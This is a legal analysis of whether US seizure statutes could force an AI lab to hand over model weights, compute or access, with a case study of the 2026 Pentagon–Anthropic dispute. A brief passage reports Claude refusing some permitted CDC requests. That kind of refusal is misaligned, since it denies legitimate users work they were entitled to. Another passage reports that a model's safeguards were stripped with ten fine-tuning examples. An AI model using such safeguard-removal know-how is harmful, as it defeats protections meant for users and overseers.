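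A lab could use the same dictionaries, since Congress passed the Selective Service section only 26 years after the 1922 trade law. The argument about remedies is less useful to a lab, because section 18 lets the government seize plants rather than the articles themselves and would still work if an article could be a file. A lab might have a stronger argument based on the word "quantity". The President decides what quantity of the articles to order, which makes sense for rifles but not for a file that the buyer can copy as often as it likes.

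The second precedent is a criminal case about source code. In 2009, Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of code from Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany as he was leaving the bank. A jury convicted him under a law against transporting stolen "goods, wares, merchandise", among other charges. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out that conviction because he had taken only intangible property. It cited an earlier ruling that truckers' payment codes were not goods because they were "simply sequences of digits", a description that also fits model weights.

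The government could reply that courts read criminal laws narrowly. But refusing a mandatory order is also a crime, so a lab could ask the court to read that law just as narrowly.

Respectable authority supports the government's position, and Judge Newman cited much of it in dissent in ClearCorrect's case. Customs officials ruled in 1998 that software arriving over the internet was merchandise. In 2006 the Labor Department decided to treat software as an article regardless of how the seller delivered it. Newman also quoted a Supreme Court instruction to read an old copyright law "in the light of drastic technological change". Outside trade law, a federal appeals court held in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991) that software could be a "good" under the Uniform Commercial Code. But most of these decisions interpret other laws, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable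 reading of an unclear statute.

The government could also argue that an AI model falls under the word "materials". In 2009 the Federal Circuit rejected a claim that software could not be a "material or apparatus" under patent law. The ClearCorrect majority considered that phrase unrelated to "articles", but both seizure statutes also contain the word "materials". The government could add that the Defense Production Act defines "materials" to include technical information that goes with the use of goods. A lab would answer that Congress needed a special definition to get that result and wrote none for the older statutes. The lab has the better argument, because people do not ordinarily call a file a material.

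"Products" is the most favorable word for the government, but it helps only under the Title 10 section, because the Selective Service section uses it only in a separate rule for steel. Software companies call what they sell products. The trial judge in Aleynikov's case found that Goldman's trading system was a product because programmers had built it. The Second Circuit reversed his conviction on that charge too, but because Goldman had not produced the system for commerce. A lab does sell the use of its models. The government could also point out that Congress re-enacted the Title 10 section in 1993, when software was already a large industry. A lab would say that Congress was only merging two older provisions and did not mean to widen them.

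The same arguments apply to the source code a lab uses to train and run its models. The armed forces would have more trouble justifying an order for it, though, because they could use the weights directly, whereas the training code is mainly for making new models.

### Ordering the weights on a drive

The government could avoid much of this dispute by ordering a physical object with the model's weights on it. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

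Both precedents leave room for such an order. Prost noted that ClearCorrect's data had not arrived on a compact disc or thumb drive. The Second Circuit expressly declined to decide whether stealing code on a disc would have counted. A year later it upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, a former Société Générale trader. He had copied and printed thousands of pages of the bank's code, according to Crowell's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013). The ruling in *United States v. Agrawal* (2013) is weaker support than it looks because Agrawal had not properly raised the objection at trial, so the judges checked only for plain error.

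A lab would argue that the drive is a pretext, because the Army can buy blank drives anywhere and really wants the information and the right to use it. The government could answer that a map's value also lies almost entirely in its information, yet the Army can surely order maps. That is a good answer, and it makes ordering the weights on a drive the government's best chance of getting them under the Selective Service section.

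The government could also order servers with the model already installed. Google began selling its Gemini models this way in 2025, on hardware that customers keep in their own buildings. Such a server is clearly an article. A lab that has never sold hardware could object that it has no facility capable of producing servers, but the government could supply the machines and order only the drives with the model on them.

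### Access to a model as a service

Most customers send a request to the lab, whose computers run the model and send back an answer. They never receive the model itself, so in ordinary language the lab is providing a service.

The Defense Production Act covers "materials, services, and facilities". Rozenshtein considers it well established that the act lets the government go ahead of other customers for a commercial model. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reports a suggestion that the government use the act to get priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. The memo's opening list of possible legal authorities includes about eleven laws and powers, some quite remote from AI, but omits both seizure statutes.

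Congress also knew how to describe services in the 1940s. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 defined war contracts to include maintenance, storage, repair and transportation, but its seizure provision mentioned only manufacture, production and mining. Congress again left services out when it wrote section 18 five years later.

The government might argue that a model's answers are articles. This argument could work for a job with a definite result, such as an Army order for printed translations of 10,000 captured documents, because the translations would be physical goods however the lab produced them. It would not work for an officer who needs to question a model throughout the day, because an order could not describe what he is buying as a list of finished documents.

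Executive Order 12742 gives the government some further support because it covers orders for energy and civil transportation. Electricity and transport are hard to describe as material things, so President Bush may have read the statutes broadly. But he also relied on the First World War statute on ships and war material, and an executive order cannot expand an act of Congress. Prost's opinion supports the opposite view on electricity, which tariff officials treated as an intangible rather than an article.

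An order for continuing access to a model would therefore probably fail under both statutes. A lab that refused it would still be taking a risk, because a judge might agree with the government that the deal is for the supply of a product.

### Military use and wartime need

The Selective Service section covers only purchases that Congress has authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces". That phrase most likely limits the purchase rather than the type of goods, so the Army could order a model that millions of civilians also use.

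The buyer is more likely to be the difficulty, because the section covers only orders that are exclusively for the armed forces. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to agencies across the federal government for $1. A joint purchase of that kind would have civilian users, so it would not qualify. The Central Intelligence Agency could not use the section for its own needs either, since it is a civilian agency. To use the section, the government would have to write a separate military order and find an authorization from Congress that covers it.

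The Title 10 section has no such requirement, but the goods must be "necessary". A lab could argue that its model is not necessary if the armed forces can buy a similar one from a willing competitor. The government would reply that goods can be necessary even when several companies make them, which is the more natural reading. An army that needs shells may order them from any capable factory, and Congress in 1916 can hardly have meant to let each manufacturer refuse because another could fill the order.

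The lab would do better to dispute whether the government needs the model. The government could easily defend a wartime order for a model that analyzes satellite images of enemy missile sites. It would have more trouble defending an order for a general chatbot to draft personnel reports, although few judges would want to overrule the armed forces on what they need during a war.

### Montgomery Ward and the meaning of "production"

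Once a company refuses a valid order, the next question is what the government may seize. Courts examined this most closely in the case of Montgomery Ward, a retailer with about 70,000 employees and more than 600 stores.

Ward's chairman, Sewell Avery, fought the National War Labor Board for years over union contracts. In April 1944, after a strike by about 5,500 employees, President Roosevelt had the Commerce Department take over the company's Chicago properties, and soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The government left in May, but Ward continued to defy the board, and a strike began in Detroit in December. On December 28 the Army seized stores, warehouses and offices in nine places, from New York to California. The government went to court the same day to have the seizure declared lawful.

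The law then in force covered facilities "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war effort. Ward owned three factories, one of which made carburetors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft. The government had held that one since May, and Roosevelt's December order covered none of the three. The case therefore depended on whether a company that sells other people's goods is engaged in production.

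Judge Philip Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled on January 27, 1945, that distribution is not production. He could find no dictionary that defined production to include it. The government had cited cases about facilities useful to the war, but he read the act as authorizing the government to seize only facilities equipped to produce useful things. He also thought it inconceivable that Congress had left the most severe part of the act to guesswork. Time called his decision "a resounding judicial slap" for the government's labor policy. Sullivan suspended the ruling during the appeal, so the Army stayed in the seized facilities.

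In June 1945, the Seventh Circuit reversed the district judge by two votes to one in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*. Judge Evans borrowed a definition from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on wages and hours, which counted handling and transporting goods as part of producing them. He reasoned that Congress must have meant "production" to add something to "manufacture", and that courts should read war laws broadly. He also counted against Ward the 35,466 applications it had filed for scarce goods, which it described as needed for the war effort.

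Evans then went much further, writing that children who collected waste paper and people who sold war bonds were also engaged in production. On that view, almost any wartime work would seem to count as production. Judge Sparks dissented and adopted Sullivan's opinion as his own.

The Supreme Court set aside the Seventh Circuit's judgment that November, in *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. U.S.* (1945), so lawyers can cite both opinions only for their reasoning.

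### Whether a data center is a plant or facility

The two current statutes resolve the Ward dispute differently. The Selective Service section, as it appears in the U.S. Code, treats a facility as capable of producing goods if it is "producing or furnishing" them. "Furnishing" has the broad meaning that the government had to read into "production" in 1945. If Ward refused to fill an Army order for boots today, the government could argue that Ward's warehouse furnished boots, without having to dispute the dictionary meaning of "production".

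If a lab refuses an order for drives that hold its model weights, the data center where it keeps the weights is a place that could furnish those drives. The lab would answer that "other facility" comes after "plant" and "mine", and that courts often limit a general term at the end of a list to the same kind of thing as the items before it. Here that would be a place that makes or extracts physical goods. But people regularly call data centers facilities, and data centers resemble factories in their machinery and power use. A court would probably accept that a data center is covered, as long as the original order was for articles or materials.

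The Title 10 section helps the government much less. It covers a "plant" equipped to "manufacture" arms, ammunition, parts or necessary supplies for the armed forces. Evans's best textual argument was that "production" had to mean more than "manufacture", but Congress did not use "production" in this seizure clause.

The government would say that training a model is manufacturing, because a lab uses data, electricity and machines to make something new and useful. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long defined "supplies" as all property except land, which is broad enough to include software. The counterargument is that a data center does not turn raw material into goods, and that "supplies" appears in the statute beside arms and ammunition, which suggests a narrower meaning. The owner also could not readily turn the building into an arms factory, because it has power and cooling but no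 machine tools.

The lab should win that argument. If it did, the government could not seize its data center under the Title 10 section, though an executive who refused to deliver weights in wartime might face prison, because weights may be "products". The government could still seize a factory that assembles servers, if the company owned one and the factory could make supplies for the armed forces.

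### Weights and code inside a seized data center

If the government validly seized a data center, it might be able to use a model there without showing that weights are an article. The Selective Service section lets the President take a facility "and operate it". Operating a modern factory means using the software that controls its machines, so the government would argue that operating an AI data center means running the models installed there.

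This argument is strongest when the lab owns the data center and the seized machines already run the model. It is weaker if officials want to copy the weights to a military network, because removing something from a facility is not operating it. The lab would also say that the government may use the plant only for the "production of such articles or materials" as it needs, which reopens the dispute over whether a model's answers are articles.

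Encryption could also be a practical obstacle, because a lab may keep the keys to its weights outside the plant. Congress did not expressly require the owner of a seized plant to hand over keys or passwords, so the government might need a separate court order to get them.

### Which labs own their compute

Under the Selective Service section, the government can seize only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order. This limit matters because some leading labs rent most of their compute.

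| Lab | Main sources of compute | Who controls the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Mostly its own data centers, with chips it designs itself | Google |
| SpaceX, which makes the Grok models | Its Colossus data centers around Memphis, part of which it rents to others | SpaceX, though a finance company may own some of the chips |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centers, with some leased or rented capacity | Meta, for the most part |
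| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others | Mostly the cloud companies |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | Mostly the cloud companies |

Even labs that build their own sites do not always own them outright. In October 2025 Meta agreed to put its largest data center project, in Louisiana, into a joint venture in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80 percent. Meta leases the site back. Anthropic, by contrast, may come to control more of its own machines. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York with the company Fluidstack.

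"Of such person" most naturally means that the company owns the facility. In 2011 the Supreme Court read "invention of the contractor" in a patent law to mean an invention that the contractor owned. The government could argue that a long lease is enough, since a tenant with sole use of a building has a property right in it. That argument would be reasonable for a site that one lab rents as a whole, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. The government would take over Anthropic's lease rights, and SpaceX would remain the owner. The argument would fail for a lab that rents a changing share of the servers in Amazon's buildings.

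The Title 10 section is broader on this point, because a refusal by the person "owning or operating" the plant is enough to allow seizure. A company that ran a shell factory under contract could lose it to the government even if someone else owned the building. A typical cloud customer, however, only runs software in the data center and neither owns nor operates it.

### When the order has to go to the cloud company

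If a lab rents its machines, the government would usually have to send the order to the cloud company. To get servers that Anthropic rents from Amazon, for example, the government could order them from Amazon for the Army's use, and it could order up to $25 million worth without waiting for Congress. The order should be for specific machines, either delivered to a base or set aside for the Army, because an order for remote computing time would look like an order for a service. Amazon might object that it supplies computing and does not furnish servers. The government would point out that renting equipment is a common way of supplying it.

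Amazon would have little reason to refuse, since it has a large government business to protect and no objection to the order. It could put the Army's order first and move the machines from Anthropic to the Army. Anthropic would then lose its compute without any seizure and without receiving an order it could contest. If Amazon did refuse, the literal text would let the President take any Amazon facility, even one unrelated to computing, such as a book warehouse.

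Getting the machines would not give the government the model, but cloud companies hold copies of some models because they sell access to them. Amazon, for example, runs copies of Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter. The government might order a copy from Amazon, arguing that Amazon already furnishes the model to customers. Amazon could reply that it has permission to run the model but not to hand over a copy. A mandatory order takes precedence over other orders, but a license limit is not an order, and neither statute clearly overrides such a limit.

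Seizing a cloud data center would also affect customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. A single building may run software for hospitals, banks and other government agencies. Neither statute requires the government to protect these customers or to limit a seizure to one customer's racks. The government could still choose to take only part of a building, as it did with General Motors' warehouse.

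Many of these customers might get no payment from the government. A company that leases a particular room in the data center has a property right, and could claim compensation if the government took it. Most cloud customers have only a contract for computing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a customer had lost a contract to buy steel below the market price because the government took the steel company's entire output for 1918. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the customer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. Cloud customers would probably have to seek compensation from the cloud company, whose contract may excuse it from providing service when the government intervenes.

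Customers' data would still have some protection. A 1986 law generally requires the government to get a warrant or use another legal process before a cloud company hands over customers' files, and taking possession of a building under section 18 is not a warrant. A careful agency would therefore keep the cloud company's staff in charge of other customers' systems and take only the machines it needed.

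### The assets under each statute

Employees are the one asset that neither statute purports to cover. They are not articles, products or facilities, and an order to a company does not oblige any individual to stay in his job. This may matter more for an AI lab than for a shell factory. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard discusses tacit knowledge, or unwritten skills, as part of what makes a leading lab fragile. The government could run an existing model without the researchers who trained it, but it would struggle to build the next one.

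The ratings in the table apply to orders that meet all the other conditions of the statute. "Clear" means the wording covers the asset, "arguable" means a court could rule for either side, and "unlikely" means the company should win.

| Asset | Selective Service section | Title 10 section |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Clear for an order to a company that makes or sells them, because they are articles. The government could also use chips inside a facility it validly seized. | Clear for an order to a manufacturer, because they are products. Seizing chips installed in a data center is unlikely. |
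| Data center buildings | Arguable, with the government ahead. "Other facility" is broad, but the building must be one "of" the company that defaulted. | Unlikely. A data center does not manufacture arms or physical supplies. |
| Model weights | Arguable if the government orders them on a drive. Unlikely if it orders a download, because "articles" probably means material things. | Arguable in either form, because software is commonly called a product. |
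| Source code | Arguable on a drive or paper, but the government would have trouble showing that Congress authorized its purchase for the armed forces. | Arguable as a product, but it is harder to show that the armed forces need the code itself. |
| Model access | Unlikely. It is a service, and the section covers only articles and materials. | Unlikely. It is a service, and "products" does not naturally include one. |
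| Staff | Unlikely. The section covers goods and facilities, and employees may resign. | Unlikely. The government may order products from a company but cannot draft its employees. |

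## The Pentagon's 2026 demand on Anthropic worked through both statutes

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Instead, he barred the company from Pentagon work. The dispute never reached the two seizure statutes, but the court record is detailed enough to work out what might have happened if it had.

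### From the January directive to the ban

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

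In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told the company to drop all its restrictions. It agreed to drop most but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Rozenshtein, the department had 180 days to do so.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei said publicly on February 26 that the company could not "in good conscience"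 agree.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

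### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws that must be challenged in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban on March 26 and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the administration had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and that the law Hegseth cited did not let him forbid contractors to deal with the company. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

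The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25, a panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority also found no constitutional violation.

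Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

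The Pentagon has been replacing Claude regardless of what the court decides. Officials planned to move all classified AI work to other companies' models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The reasons each side gave

Amodei's objections were partly practical. He told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He said the limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail, and that he was not questioning the military's expertise. But he also called the limits essential to the company's purpose. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

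Hegseth's main reason was that the President and his appointees decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no "veto power" over them. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government dropped that claim in San Francisco, where nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on military systems. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

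The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a better case for the government, one that does not depend on sabotage. It argues that a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk whatever its intentions. This is a sound reason to change suppliers, and it would also be a reason to compel one if no other company could supply an adequate model.

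### Whether anyone invoked the seizure statutes

No official is known to have cited either seizure statute during the dispute. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which does not allow the government to take over a company. Trump made a broader threat without naming a law, writing that if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences. Hegseth also declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, but did not say what obliged it to.

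Neither post was a valid mandatory order. A company's refusal can count as default only after the company learns that the order comes under section 18, and neither official specified any goods, quantity or price. If Anthropic had stopped supplying the Pentagon in March, the government might have sued over its contracts, but it could not have seized anything under section 18. Amodei's refusal on February 26 would not have justified seizure either, because he was turning down a contract term.

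Hegseth also could not have carried out a seizure alone, because Executive Order 12742 leaves that decision to the President.

### Three demands under the Defense Production Act

The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein argued that the legality of a Defense Production Act order would depend on what the Pentagon asked for. If it wanted the ordinary Claude ahead of other customers, its authority was well established, but Anthropic was not refusing to provide that.

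The more likely demand was for Claude without the two contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. It could cite the President's power under the act to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions were part of the product and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was certain to win, though the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

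The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safeguards built into the model. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is unclear whether the Defense Production Act lets the government demand one. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who reports that some agencies believe it does but thinks Congress would have had to grant that power more clearly. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

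The seizure statutes do not mention services or conditions of sale, which weakens the government's position on priority access and new terms. But both expressly cover goods that a company could make and does not, so they avoid the uncertainty that Baker describes about retraining.

### Priority access under the seizure statutes

An order for faster access to a model running on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers would probably fail under both statutes, because it is an order for a service. The government could order a copy of the model on a drive instead. The armed forces would then run it on their own hardware and would not need priority over other users.

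That is close to how the Pentagon already received Claude. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partner companies. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's part in a deployment is to provide the model. The government could therefore say it was ordering something Anthropic already supplied, which would help show that the company was capable of filling the order.

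The $25 million limit would constrain an order under the Selective Service section. The 2025 agreement allowed spending of up to $200 million over two years, or about $8.3 million a month. At that rate, the Pentagon could order three months of supply without notifying Congress. It might get longer use from a single copy of the model, depending on the price, since a copy works as long as the armed forces have hardware to run it.

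If the government ordered priority access, Anthropic could prevent a seizure by filling the order. It had never objected to supplying the military first, and it would have no reason to refuse an order that kept its two restrictions in place.

### The same model on new terms

Hegseth wanted the two restrictions removed. How Anthropic supplies the military affects what an order would achieve. The restrictions are promises in a contract. According to Judge Lin, the company cannot see what military users ask a deployed model and has no technical means of enforcing the restrictions.

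Suppose the Pentagon ordered a copy under section 18, and Anthropic delivered it on time with its usual usage policy attached. The President would have no clear basis for taking possession, because the goods would be of the right kind and quality and none of the four grounds for seizure mentions conditions on use. If the Pentagon then ignored the policy, Anthropic could claim breach of contract or copyright infringement. But under federal law, a copyright owner can recover only money when the government uses a work without permission, so a court would not order the Pentagon to stop.

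If Anthropic instead kept the drive until the Pentagon signed its terms, the government would call this a refusal to furnish the goods, which is a fair description under either statute. Anthropic's best defense would be the priorities regulation, which lets a supplier reject an order when the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Both restrictions had been in Anthropic's military terms from the beginning. However, the Commerce Department can override that protection, and the government might avoid the regulation by placing the order directly under the statute.

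Anthropic would therefore reduce the risk of seizure by delivering the model and reserving its rights in writing. This is a poor outcome for a company with a moral objection, because the armed forces could then use the model for any lawful task it would perform.

### Retraining and the words "kind or quality"

A trained model can refuse a task even when the contract allows it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Claude Gov already has fewer restrictions than the commercial version, but removing a restriction from the contract would not remove any refusals that came from the model's training.

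Under both statutes, the President may seize a plant over goods of the wrong "kind" or "quality". The government would argue that these words cover a model without safeguards, because an army can require a model to carry out every lawful military request just as it can specify the alloy when it orders steel. Anthropic would reply that the words describe goods within a type the company makes or could make, and that a model that will do anything lawful is a different type.

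The government has the better argument if the weights themselves count as goods, because section 18 lets the President decide whether a facility could readily be converted to making what he ordered. Anthropic had already made special versions of Claude for the government, so it would have trouble claiming that it could not make another.

If the Pentagon required a model that could reliably choose targets without human supervision, Anthropic might try to supply one and fail, as Amodei's warnings suggest. That failure could be enough for seizure under the Selective Service section, but not under the Title 10 section, which requires a refusal. In wartime the company would therefore prefer a Title 10 order, at least on this point.

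### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. If a lab makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to remove the model's safeguards could be compelled speech. Rozenshtein points to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court accepted that some automated selection of online posts is protected expression. Anthropic could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with a message she opposed.

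The government would reply that it was ordering a tool. Soldiers who ask a model to sort satellite images do not take its answers as Anthropic's opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to admit military recruiters, reasoning that a law school does not endorse the military's policies by hosting a recruiter. Several justices in *Moody* also questioned how far protection for algorithms should go.

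Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, partly because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The seizure statutes do let the government compel production, so it would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. But they don't expressly cover writing software, and a judge worried about free speech would have a reason to read them narrowly.

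The objection is strongest when Anthropic's own researchers must write the examples and instructions that give the model its new values, and much weaker if the government gets the weights and retrains the model itself. Retraining may not take many people. In 2023 researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models with ten training examples. That model was far less capable than today's, and its safeguards were simpler, but the experiment shows that removing a model's refusals can be much easier than building the model.

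Anthropic would have a separate First Amendment claim if an order followed its public criticism. Judge Lin treated Amodei's statements as protected speech and required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without them. She did not decide whether training a model is speech. The D.C. Circuit panel found no constitutional violation in the Pentagon's related ban, so a company could not count on every court to follow her approach.

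### How long each step would have taken

The table assumes that the government had started the formal process on February 24 and given Anthropic the same three days to answer. It also assumes that the order was for a copy of the existing model, that a court accepted this as an order for goods, and that neither house of Congress took a formal recess.

| Step | Selective Service order up to $25 million | Selective Service order above $25 million | Title 10 order |
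|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of need | Feb. 24 | Feb. 24 | Feb. 24, with a determination that war is imminent |
| Wait after notice to Congress | None | Ends April 25 | None |
| Earliest order | Feb. 24 | April 26 | Feb. 24 |
| Deadline for an answer | Feb. 27 | April 29 | Feb. 27 |
| Earliest possession after a refusal | Feb. 27 | April 29 | Feb. 27, if the lab has a "plant" that the section covers |

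If the Pentagon had used the ordinary priorities regulation, Anthropic would have had until March 10 to answer an order with the highest rating, or until March 17 to answer one with a lower rating, so Hegseth's three-day deadline would have been too short.

The Title 10 column depends on whether war was imminent when the deadline expired. It was, because the United States attacked Iran on February 28. The President could have used the section without publishing his reasons, and Anthropic's executives would then have had to decide whether to refuse, at the risk of prosecution, without knowing that an attack was hours away. If they had sued, the fighting would have started before a judge held a hearing, and the government could have cited it.

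Retraining would take longer than either statute's formal steps for a small order. Anthropic has to train a replacement for a deployed Claude rather than patch it like ordinary software, and cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations. If the government took possession because Anthropic had not done this in three days, it would be relying on a deadline nobody could meet, although under section 18 the President's own view of what was possible would count.

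### What the government could run on the first day

If the President had a valid basis for seizure and sent officials to take possession of Anthropic, they would not need to restart the Claude models already on military networks, because those run without the company. But Anthropic rents most of its computing from cloud companies, so the officials might control its offices and perhaps a leased data center, while most of the chips it uses would be in buildings the order did not cover.

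Officials who occupied an Anthropic office would not gain control of its cloud accounts. Engineers reach the servers through personal logins and security keys, and a cloud company would hesitate to hand a customer's account to an officer without clear legal authority. Managers who cooperated could arrange access within hours. If they refused, the government would need help from the cloud companies or a court. The model weights would also be hard to obtain without cooperation. Anthropic announced in 2025 that access to them required approval from two people, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. These precautions are meant to stop thieves, but they would also slow down officials whom nobody at the company would help.

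With access to the accounts and weights, the government could probably keep an existing model running. It would need engineers who understood the software that divides the model among many chips, replaces failed machines and handles surges in demand. Some of these engineers work for the cloud companies and defense contractors that already run Claude.

Training the next model, by contrast, depends on knowledge that researchers rarely write down in full, such as which experiments failed, which data caused problems and how to tell that a long training run is going wrong. Researchers who objected to the seizure could resign, and California law generally lets them join a competitor at once. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Anthropic's researchers might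 have similar offers.

The government could ask another lab to take over, as the Army asked the Murray Company to run the Woods plant. Other leading labs have the necessary skills and had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but their staff might resist. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The arrangement would also reveal Anthropic's most valuable secrets to a competitor, and the government might owe a very large sum for that.

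After a seizure, the government would immediately have to decide how to handle Anthropic's customers. Neither statute makes clear whether it may keep selling a seized plant's output to civilians. Continuing the service would limit the harm and the compensation owed, but customers might not trust a government-run service with their data. The procurement ban, though less alarming than a seizure would be, gives some idea of how they might react. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of dealing with it, and the company estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, according to Judge Lin.

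### Whether seizure would destroy what it took

Many people think that seizing a lab would destroy most of its value because researchers would leave and customers would switch to a rival. On this view, the lab's best model would fall behind within months because nobody would be left to build its successor, and the government would end up paying rent for a lab that no longer functioned.

The opposite view is that a seizure could work because the armed forces may want only the model that the lab has today. The Pentagon's use of Claude is good evidence that this is feasible, since Anthropic could neither enter the military systems nor control the model running there. A war that lasts a few weeks could end before the model is out of date. Officials might also need only a handful of cooperative employees to start, if those employees know the credentials and the serving software.

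The second view is more convincing for short, limited uses of an existing model. But it also weakens the case for taking the company, because the government could use a copy of the weights for the same purposes without taking over the offices, customers or staff. Taking the company also would not give the government the willing people it would need to make better models next year.

### Why a threat might be enough

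Rozenshtein thought Hegseth's threat could work without a court victory, as long as it was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. He quotes Baker's remark that the mere "availability of potential authority" can sometimes produce an agreement. The government gives up almost nothing by making a threat, while the company has to consider prison terms for its executives, nervous investors and customers, and years in court. A threat of seizure would add the possible loss of control over its business.

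The threat to use the Defense Production Act did not persuade Anthropic, which refused two days after the meeting, although negotiations continued into March. Other labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, xAI for classified work and others for unclassified work, but there is no evidence that they did so out of fear of the Act, and they may have just wanted the contracts.

The government also weakened its position by making two conflicting threats. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national defense, but the supply chain designation treated it as a danger. A section 18 order would require a finding that prompt delivery was in the interest of national security, which is hard to reconcile with an order to remove the same product within 180 days. Courts might still defer to the finding. The government could say that it needed the model's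 abilities but distrusted the company's control over future versions. In the spring, some agencies were reportedly starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

### Why officials have used other tools

A procurement ban is much easier to carry out than a seizure. Officials do not have to pay rent, run a business or persuade anyone to stay at work. The Pentagon can choose its suppliers in peace or war, and it had other labs to turn to. But a ban gives the armed forces less of the product they wanted. It lets the Pentagon punish a company or avoid depending on it, which may be what Hegseth had decided to do by the end of February.

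Export controls also give officials influence over AI companies, which depend on selling chips and services abroad. Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export control law from ordinary judicial review. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licenses. The government secured that agreement without having to take over a factory or prove that a company had refused an order. A January 2025 rule would also have required licenses to export the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Export controls can keep a model from leaving the country but cannot force a lab to provide it to the military.

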